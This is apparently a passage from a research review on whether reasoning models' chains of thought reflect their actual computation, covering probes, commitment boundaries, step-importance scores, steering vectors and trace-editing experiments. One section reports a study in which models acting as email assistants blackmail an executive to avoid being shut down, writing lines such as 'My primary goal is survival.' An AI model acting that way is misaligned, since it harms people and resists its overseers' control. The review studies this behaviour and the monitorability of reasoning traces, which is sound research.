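The researchers repeated the analysis on MMLU-Redux with four smaller models trained on R1's outputs. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. Accuracy started higher in the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which differed little from one another, and highest in R1, with 671 billion. This agrees with what Lanham and colleagues found in older models. However, probes at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model failed, perhaps because the probes' training was unstable.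 R1 also differs from the smaller models in its training as well as its size.

#### What an answer probe detects

An answer probe might detect an option the model is about to mention, whether or not the model eventually chooses it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested this by training separate probes for the next option and the final answer at the same positions. In an artificial task, Qwen3.5-4B had to choose among several candidates. Just before it named a wrong candidate for the first time, probes recovered that candidate 97% of the time (23% by chance) and the final answer 22% of the time (19% by chance). The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it, with probe accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

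A setup closer to that of Boppana and colleagues gave the opposite result. It used Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, questions from MMLU and an attention probe over the whole trace so far. The probes beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23 points when predicting the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the advantage for the final answer was 40 points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not simply solving the questions.

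This supports the main finding of *Reasoning Theater*, at least for multiple-choice questions. But the two experiments differ in model, task, probe and position, so it is unclear what reversed the result. A high score from an answer probe therefore counts as evidence of an early answer only after it is compared with the next option.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the step at which the answer settles. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence p(i), based on the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

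i* = the sentence i with the largest value of p(i) − p(i − 1)

The table shows an invented trace of five sentences.

| Sentence | Confidence after it | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Sentence 3 is the boundary, and its rise is 3.7 times the next largest. Any trace in which confidence rises has a largest rise, so the evidence that answers settle suddenly has to come from how large that rise is compared with the others. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was mostly close to either its starting level or its final level. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between those two levels.

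The boundary's position varied mainly with the model family. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In the most extreme case, 87% of the tokens came after the boundary. Scalena and colleagues call these later tokens "epiphenomenal", meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. They caution that the tokens may still have effects their method can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with a later question in the conversation.

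The steps before the boundary often affected the answer. In some gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, the model first gave one or more other answers, to which it assigned an average probability of 0.69, and later replaced them. These traces were 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. They also show a limit of the definition, which depends on knowing the final answer. Partway through a trace, a confident guess that the model will later reject can look like a settled answer.

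#### Which traces the study leaves out

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These filters ensure that there is a change to locate, but the study therefore can't estimate how often a trace is unnecessary from the start. The filters probably also remove most traces that end in a wrong answer, including some in which the model keeps wavering.

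The researchers measured only the first token of each answer. If a model writes the number 49 as "4" and "9", its confidence in 49 is then hard to separate from its confidence in 420. They also discarded traces with this problem, about 9% of the total. For Gemma on AIME 2025, however, it affected 57% of 90 traces, so that result is based on about 39.

### Corrupting numbers before and after the boundary

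If the tail has no effect, damaging it should not change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by changing a random share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the trace at the boundary and corrupted numbers in the remaining part.

| Share of numbers corrupted | Answers unchanged, corruption before the boundary | Answers unchanged, corruption after the boundary |
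|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the conditions are not alike. When the corruption came after the boundary, the model still had an intact earlier part that was enough to produce the answer, whereas corruption before the boundary left it no intact text to work from. A fairer test would keep the whole trace in both conditions and corrupt as many figures before the boundary as after it. The model might then use the intact later part to recover from early errors, which would shrink the difference.

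The tail also mattered. Corrupting half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the intact part before the boundary was sufficient by itself.

That sensitivity need not mean that the model was still working on the problem, because the end of a trace often repeats the answer and the model may copy the last one it finds. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed this with worked solutions to GSM8K problems that end with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line but left the reasoning intact, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

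When Garcia put a wrong answer line after correct reasoning, accuracy fell to almost zero in models with about 7 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in larger models. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B about 1%. But these models were reading solutions the researcher supplied, and they may treat their own traces differently.

Garcia also provides evidence that answers are not generally settled early. While the models were writing their own solutions, fewer than 5% of answers were fixed early. A model that copies an answer line at the end may still have worked out that answer step by step.

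### The True-Thinking Score

The commitment boundary divides a trace into two parts. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, instead scored every step. Their True-Thinking Score measures how much altering a step changes the model's confidence in its original final answer. To alter a step, they change its numbers by up to 3, or delete the step if it has none, and then force an answer straight after that step.

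They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered:

- A = confidence with the original step − confidence with the altered step, given intact earlier steps
- B = the same difference, given altered earlier steps
- Score = (|A| + |B|) / 2

The invented figures below show why one comparison isn't enough.

| Step | Confidence, intact earlier steps (original / altered step) | Confidence, altered earlier steps (original / altered step) | Score |
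|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a calculation by another method | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.255 |
| Combines two earlier results | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Comments on the method | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0 |

When the earlier steps are intact, the repeated calculation seems useless because the model already has the result. Its influence appears only when the earlier numbers are wrong. The step that combines two results has influence only when those results are right, since it can't lead to the right answer otherwise. Because the score uses absolute values, a harmful step can score as high as a helpful one.

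Most steps scored very low. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, the average score on AIME problems was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. In newer and larger models, Zhao and colleagues counted steps that scored 0.005 or less, which they call decorative. On MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% in the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though not always.

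High and low scores alternated within a trace, and later steps scored higher on average. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the end of a trace has no effect on the answer. Later steps may score higher partly because they often state the answer, which the model can copy when the earlier numbers are wrong.

Early plans may score low because the method relies on forced answers. A low score therefore means a step has little immediate effect on the answer, but the step may still have shaped the rest of the trace.

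Experiments that removed steps from finished traces give the score some independent support. Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on 300 shortened traces, and its average trace on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens with no loss of accuracy. The paper reports this one-third reduction as 66%, which is actually the share of tokens that remained.

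#### A direction for using or ignoring a step

Zhao and colleagues then asked whether the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps is visible in a model's activations. They averaged the activations at the last token of steps that scored at least 0.9, and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. They call the resulting vector the TrueThinking direction.

The researchers use the vector in two tests. The engagement test uses cases where the model answers correctly despite an altered step. They add the vector to that step's activations and count how often the answer becomes wrong, as it might if the model began to rely on the error. The disengagement test uses cases where the altered step led the model to a wrong answer. They subtract the vector and count how often the correct answer returns. The table compares the vector's effects with those of a random vector of the same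 length, on problems from the AMC mathematics competitions.

| Model | Engagement, random vector | Engagement, TrueThinking | Disengagement, random vector | Disengagement, TrueThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.0% | 55.0% | 26.9% | 55.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.5% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 4.5% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

A vector derived from AMC problems also worked on MATH and AIME. Adding it to a step nearly tripled the attention the step received, and subtracting it reduced that attention by about a third. How much a model uses a step therefore seems to depend partly on a property of the step's activations that researchers can change without editing its words.

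The engagement results differ from the random control much more than the disengagement results do. Random vectors often succeeded in the disengagement test, perhaps because any disruption can stop a model from using a misleading step. The engagement test has a different weakness because it counted any wrong answer as a success. Checking whether the wrong answer followed from the altered number would test more directly whether the model had used the step.

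### Stopping early

If the end of a trace adds nothing, stopping before it should not reduce accuracy. Boppana and colleagues tested this with R1 by ending the trace once their probe was confident enough and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy was 97% of the original in both cases. The paper's abstract gives different savings, of up to 80% and 30% respectively, with "similar accuracy".

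That method requires a fixed list of options. To handle open-ended problems, Scalena and colleagues instead trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to recognise whether the model had no answer, a temporary one or its final one. For gpt-oss-20b on other problems from that set, stopping the first time the probe detected a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length worked much worse, reducing accuracy from 80% to as low as 57%.

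The same probe also worked on the other question sets, saving 35% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond, 25% on AIME 2025 and only 6% on ZebraLogic, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. The savings of up to 55% in the study's abstract come from Gemma and Qwen3-14B, while the 35% in its conclusion is the highest figure for gpt-oss-20b when the researchers waited for two signs in a row.

Datta and colleagues report that using a probe to stop Qwen3-4B early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Many traces clearly contain text the model doesn't need. But the losses in accuracy show that text after an apparently settled answer sometimes corrects mistakes, or that the probes sometimes stop the model before its answer has settled.

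### Task difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that task difficulty determines how early the answer is available, while Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more. Their measurements are consistent with both factors having an effect.

The results for gpt-oss-120b in *Reasoning Theater* suggest that the gap between probe and monitor depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, its gap was almost the same as R1's. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's gap nearly vanished, but gpt-oss-120b's remained at 0.227, about half its value on the easier MMLU-Redux questions. With only two models to compare, the difference could come from the model family, the particular model or the weaker transfer of gpt-oss-120b's probe.

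The boundary study was unlikely to find a large effect of difficulty because it dropped questions that a model could answer correctly without a trace, the kind on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gap. The remaining questions were difficult for that model, whichever set they came from. The studies also measure different things, since one cannot tell from the position of the largest jump in confidence whether a reader of the text could have predicted the answer.

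Datta and colleagues applied no such filter, and their results don't favour either explanation alone. The same model could keep its first answer in more than half of its multiple-choice traces but in a fifth or fewer of its traces on numeric problems, a larger difference than any between models on the same task. Model family still mattered on the numeric problems, where gpt-oss-20b changed its answer more often than the Qwen3 models and wrote a smaller share of its tokens after the last change. But on multiple-choice questions, gpt-oss-20b at high effort wrote the largest share after the last change, so which family wrote the larger share depended on the task. On three harder sets, including GPQA-Diamond and problems from AIME 2026, between 32% and 67% of tokens still came after the last change.

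A plausible reading is that how hard a question is for a model largely determines whether it needs the trace to reach its answer, while training influences how long it keeps writing afterwards. The addition problems used by Lanham and colleagues are the cleanest evidence for the first claim, because they vary in difficulty but keep the same format. A similar experiment on current reasoning models from several families, including questions they can answer without a trace, would test both claims.

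## Do expressions of doubt mark a real change of course?

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", even after the answer seems settled. If the model reaches the same answer with or without them, much of the alternation between exploring and consolidating is a habit of style. The phrases may be part of the computation if they appear when the likely answer is changing, but that correlation wouldn't show that they cause the change, which might have happened without them.

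### Doubt in confident and less confident traces

Besides comparing probes with the text, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark "inflection points" in traces by R1 and gpt-oss-120b. These are backtracks (the model corrects earlier reasoning), realisations (an insight changes the direction of its reasoning) and reconsiderations (it questions what it has written). They counted each paragraph as a step.

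The researchers classed a trace as high-confidence if the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514 met this condition. The table gives the number of inflection points per 100 steps.

| Inflection point | R1, high confidence | R1, other traces | gpt-oss-120b, high confidence | gpt-oss-120b, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
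| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtrack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. The figures show only that inflection points are about twice as frequent in less confident traces. A high-confidence R1 trace of 50 steps would still contain one inflection point on average. The less confident traces also include any in which the probe stayed at 85%, so they are not a sample of traces with large shifts. How often a model expresses doubt also depends partly on habit, because gpt-oss-120b expressed more doubt in its confident traces than R1 did in its less confident ones.

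A closer test is whether doubt and shifts in confidence happen at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20% in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and checked whether an inflection point, such as a reconsideration, followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift, which suggests that the expressed doubt followed the change in confidence. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. Shifts were not clearly more common after R1 expressed doubt on either dataset.

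For gpt-oss-120b, the main text reports that inflection points tended to come before shifts. An appendix reports that reconsiderations also followed shifts on MMLU-Redux, appearing in 59% of cases after a shift and 35% of cases without one. This relationship reversed on GPQA-Diamond, and the results also changed with the window size and threshold. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship. The probe may contribute to the inconsistency, because it combines information from the whole trace so far and could register a change some steps late.

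In a single trace, an expression of doubt may or may not mark a real change of course. In the Python example, the answer in the text and the probe's answer changed together. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

### Doubt and the correctness of steps

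Doubt might also indicate whether an individual step is correct, regardless of the final answer. In the ReasoningFlow graphs, Lee and colleagues compared three reasoning models' comments on their own steps in mathematics and science questions with a language model's judgement of whether those steps were correct. Of the steps that received a positive comment, 78.1% were judged correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones.

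This difference would not appear if expressions of doubt were filler words scattered at random. But they do not reliably show that a particular step is wrong, since nearly half of the steps that drew a negative comment were correct.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish local verification, which checks a step partway through the work, from checks of a final answer. There were 19.1 local checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer. When the model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrected ones were right. The corrected steps were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%).

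Corrections therefore do more good than harm on average. Oddly, though, almost two-thirds of the steps the models corrected were already right, according to the judge. The models may have replaced some of these steps with more useful ones, and the judge may have missed errors in others. The judge also saw the earlier steps linked to each step, so it probably saw the original when it assessed the correction, which could have made the correction look better.

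### Checks of a finished answer

Checks look much less useful once a trace contains an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and people who reviewed 426 of these points judged 94% to be correctly identified. The researchers defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

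More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with the right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflections are, because a reflection can't correct an answer that is already right. Suppose a model writes 100 traces, each with five reflections, and its first answer is right in 75 of them. If it later corrects five of the 25 wrong answers, only 1% of the 500 reflections are corrective, but they fix a fifth of the errors.

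Other results from the same study fit better with reflection being a habit. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if reflection were a response to uncertainty. Kang and colleagues also trained two models on traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Training on the longest traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points over training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. A model can thus benefit from training on traces with many checks without gaining much from the checks it makes itself.

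Scalena and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, sentences after the commitment boundary still often began with words of doubt or rechecking, but the model's forced answer hardly ever changed. This may partly follow from how the boundary is defined, since a doubt that helped overturn an answer would often fall before it.

A model can also fail to use a correct check. Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers in the steps before a check, left the check intact and forced the model to answer. In some cases the model followed the altered numbers and answered wrongly despite the correct check. When the researchers added their TrueThinking direction to the activations of these ignored checks, up to about 51% of the answers became correct, so the checks evidently contained information the model could have used. However, random vectors also restored many correct answers in the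 team's disengagement test, so some of this effect may not be specific to the direction.

### Changes of strategy with and without words

A change of strategy should be easier to recognise as a real change of course than a check, which usually keeps the same approach. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes in more than a million traces. They trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and sampled traces throughout training. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o judged whether each trace switched strategy partway through.

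Only about 6.3% of traces contained a switch in approach, and these were usually less accurate than the rest. Switches did not become more common as training went on. However, these models were weak, and a model with no good alternative gains little by changing its approach. The smallest solved 10% of the crossword clues after training and almost none of the puzzles. As with exploration, difficulty may also explain part of the link between switches and errors.

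After a model had answered, the researchers then asked it again, adding a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." This improved accuracy when the model's next-token entropy had been high, by 8.4 percentage points on MATH-500. The models' own changes of strategy did not reliably help, even when entropy was high. The prompted reconsideration gave the model a whole second attempt, which may have helped regardless of the wording.

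Models can also change course without any words of doubt. *Latent* reasoning models carry out their intermediate steps in activations instead of text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps and another then leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and those cases were 34% more accurate than the others. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The model seems to have moved from a superficial match to a better answer. Some changes of course in text-based models might therefore also leave no visible sign.

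### A direction for backtracking

Researchers can test what doubt does by making a model express more or less of it. One way is to add a steering vector to the model's activations, as with the TrueThinking direction. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, derived one for backtracking in three models trained on R1's outputs:

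1. They generated traces for 500 tasks in ten categories, including logic, spatial reasoning and creative problem solving. GPT-4o marked the passages in which the model gave up its approach for another.
2. At each layer, they averaged the activations over these passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over all the traces.
3. They scaled the result to the length of the average activation at that layer.
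4. They estimated how much adding the vector just before a backtracking passage would change the model's next-token prediction, and chose the layer with the largest effect. They left out early layers, where the vectors mostly reflect particular words.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) in backtracking passages and (1, 1) overall. The difference is (2, 0). The overall average has a length of about 1.41, so scaling the difference to that length gives the vector (1.41, 0). Adding this vector to an activation raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

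On 50 new tasks, adding the vector increased the share of backtracking text, and subtracting it reduced that share. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much backtracking the models wrote, not whether their answers changed or improved. A vector that only made "wait" more likely could produce the same result.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found evidence against that simple explanation in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their vector for inducing backtracking did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". It worked best when they computed it from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The model therefore seems to start preparing to change course before it writes any word of doubt.

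The team also computed a vector from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processed the same traces. This vector pointed in much the same direction as the reasoning model's (a cosine similarity of 0.74) and was about as effective at inducing backtracking in the reasoning model. Neither vector induced backtracking in the base model. Training on R1's outputs seems to have taught the model to backtrack in response to a signal that the base model already had.

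It is unclear what that signal represents. It was active across much of the trace and didn't reliably predict where the model would backtrack. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model use "wait" more often, though less often than adding the vector did. The model could be responding to a disturbance in its own activations, but the noise result would look the same if the model falls back on "wait" whenever its predictions are unclear.

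#### Where the behaviour comes from

A follow-up study suggests that where such behaviours come from depends on training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrids in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model determines when to steer it. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, a small network sorts the reasoning model's activations into one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, and the hybrid adds the vector for that kind to the base model's activations. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for three reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, which scored about 61% by itself.

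| Reasoning model | Training | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1 | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across three mathematics datasets and several model sizes, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

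In the hybrids, both the kind of reasoning steered towards and the timing of the steering mattered. When the researchers steered towards a random kind of reasoning in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. This is hard to explain if the behaviours are only a matter of style. But the test covers all the kinds of reasoning together, so it doesn't show the effect of backtracking alone. The two studies that did steer backtracking used models trained by imitation, which may have copied R1's expressions of doubt along with its methods.

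### Checks before and after an answer

Differences between checks made before and after reaching an answer could explain much of the conflict in this evidence. In ReasoningFlow, local corrections improved the steps they replaced, while Kang and colleagues found that checks of a finished answer mostly confirm it. Scalena and colleagues found that confident temporary answers were common before the commitment boundary and rare after it. Separate traces for the same question also tended to pass through the same temporary answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these revisions seem to depend on the problem rather than chance.

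A check may matter when the model's continuations still lead to different answers, probably regardless of whether it has already written one. In the trace about bits from *Thought Anchors*, the model had already reached 20 when it decided to check, and the conversion it then proposed led it to the correct answer, 19. Rollouts from that point could still end in either answer. If checks matter mainly in such cases, the gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points from text after the first answer would come mostly from traces in which that answer was not yet settled.

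One weakness of this explanation is that the studies behind it used different models and measured different things, such as the correctness of a step in one and the final answer in another. The finding that spontaneous changes of strategy don't reliably help under high entropy is also evidence against it, although entropy averaged over a whole response is a rough measure of whether the answer is settled.

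Resampling could test this explanation directly. Researchers would collect natural expressions of doubt from one model, note whether the trace already contains an answer at each one, and sample continuations from just before it to see whether the answer is still open. They would then compare rollouts that keep the doubt with on-policy rollouts that start from the same point with a sentence that expresses no doubt. If doubt is mostly style, the two sets should end in similar answers everywhere. If the explanation is right, their answers should differ where the answer is still open, even when the trace already states one.

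The comparison needs a control, because no sentence can change the answer much when nearly all continuations agree on it. Expressions of doubt would have to shift the answer more than other sentences do at points where continuations disagree to the same degree. Cases where nearly all continuations agree on a wrong answer would need separate analysis, because a check has the most to correct there and an average would hide a small number of successful corrections.

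## Do edits and blocked attention show how a model normally uses its trace?

In most causal experiments on traces, researchers change numbers, delete steps, copy activations or block attention. These changes can each put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, so the results may show how the model responds to interference rather than how it normally uses its trace.

When a researcher puts "12 / 3 = 5" into the pen trace, the model may carry the error through and answer £10. It may also write "Wait, 12 / 3 is 4" and answer £8, or ignore the error, continue with "4 × 2 = 8" and give the same answer. Since a model that repairs the error must have processed the altered step, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a step has no role.

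### Studying many traces instead of one

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is a poor basis for causal claims. Sampling is random, so any one trace partly reflects chance. Nobody can map the full distribution of traces for a question, but resampling shows how a chosen step changes what follows. It uses only text that the model writes itself.

The team used this approach to test whether the reasons a model states for a decision affect it. In their scenario, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Models sometimes respond with blackmail, and their traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

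Because a removed idea can reappear later in the trace, Macar and colleagues measured each sentence's resilience, the number of times they had to resample before its content stayed away:

1. They remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. They find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, they add 1 to the score and resample again from that sentence.
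4. If it is not, the content has gone and they stop.

They then recalculated each sentence's importance using only rollouts from which its content had disappeared completely:

importance++(S) = D_KL [ p(outcome | nothing similar to S appears in the continuation) ‖ p(outcome | S) ]

The ordinary measure, which requires only the immediate replacement to differ, gave similar scores to all kinds of sentence. On the new measure, plans scored clearly higher, while sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. For scale, 0.003 nats is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of blackmail. Self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences mostly rationalise the decision after the fact.

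Selecting rollouts by what the model writes after the removal weakens the result for plans. A model that resorts to blackmail will nearly always have written a plan for it, so rollouts without such a plan will rarely end in blackmail, even if the removed sentence had no effect. This bias tends to raise scores, so it does not explain the low scores for self-preservation.

A low score for sentences that state a wish to survive does not rule out that motive. The emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt, and the model could respond to them without stating the wish. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and acknowledge that their measures can't detect a motive that exists only in the model's activations.

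### Inserted sentences and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also compared off-policy and on-policy changes. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from another model's traces, or came from the same model in a different context. They sampled the on-policy sentences at the point of insertion.

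Off-policy sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while on-policy ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The same was true in a related whistleblowing scenario, and results in the blackmail scenario were similar when the team chose the insertion points at random. Off-policy sentences still had smaller effects when they were chosen with the help of the model's token probabilities.

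The researchers also classified how the text changed immediately around each insertion. The table leaves out cases where the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan changed | Mathematics, no effect | Mathematics, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
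| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled on-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, all four kinds of sentence changed the immediate plan about equally often, but only the on-policy ones had much effect on the outcome. The model may follow an inserted doubt at first and later return to its original plan. In mathematics, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no local effect, and handwritten ones changed the plan most often. So the stronger effect of on-policy text in decision-making may not extend to the math problems used in most research on traces.

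The comparison also mixes two differences, because a sentence sampled at the point of insertion both fits the model's style and responds to the idea before it. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", followed a guess about who might have a passcode, while a typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A handwritten sentence that addressed the same guess might have worked just as well. Sentences the same model wrote in another context fit its style but did no better than the other off-policy sentences, which suggests that relevance to the context is what matters.

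*Thought Editing* reports the opposite ranking in most of its tests, with inserted text steering models more effectively than on-policy resampling. So off-policy text does not always have a weak effect.

### Whether models notice the changes

In slides about the study, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction because the model treats it as "not me" or "not relevant". A model that detects only irrelevant text would accept a relevant edit, but one that detects text it didn't write might still respond to it.

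Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, gave four large open-weight models traces, half of which had been changed, and warned them that a trace might have been changed. The models usually did only slightly better than chance at telling which traces had been changed, even when the second half of a trace had been removed. Without the warning, they performed at chance. They detected changes in other models' traces about as well as in their own, which counts against the "not me" explanation.

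In a further test, the researchers told the models that a trace contained one changed step and asked them to find it. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the models found an inserted irrelevant step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased or deleted step only a few per cent of the time. Models seem to recognise irrelevant text, but not tampering in general. They may still react to changes they can't report. The most capable closed models might do better, but they can't be tested this way.

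### How well models recover from edits

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery on a large scale. They took traces from nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes. Here a step is a paragraph. The model then continued eight times from each altered trace, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

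The table lists the changes and shows how the length of the trace changed in two of the models, leaving out the inserted text.

| Change | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +1% | +8% |
| Paraphrase the whole trace so far | −62% | −44% |
| Insert random characters into the last step | +6% | +6% |
| Replace the last step with unrelated Wikipedia text | +54% | +167% |
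| Add a wrong step | +10% | +16% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +15% | +18% |
| Replace the last step with the start of an unrelated trace | +22% | +35% |

Most models recovered nearly every time. In one comparison, with changes made 30% of the way through the trace, QwQ-32B was robust in 99.3% of cases, R1-Distill-Llama-8B in 94.0% and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 65.3%. Early changes did more harm than late ones. Strong models also recovered from repeated errors. After five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, QwQ-32B still solved 99.1% of the logic problems. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

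Because models recover this often, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a step was unused. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, and the model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem's actual condition, so it had clearly processed the false rule. But the rates probably overstate how well models recover in general, because every model could already solve these problems and could often work out the answer again from the question. *Process or Result?* (2025) found that manipulated tokens at the end of a trace can make a model disregard correct steps, so recovery also depends on what the researcher changes and where.

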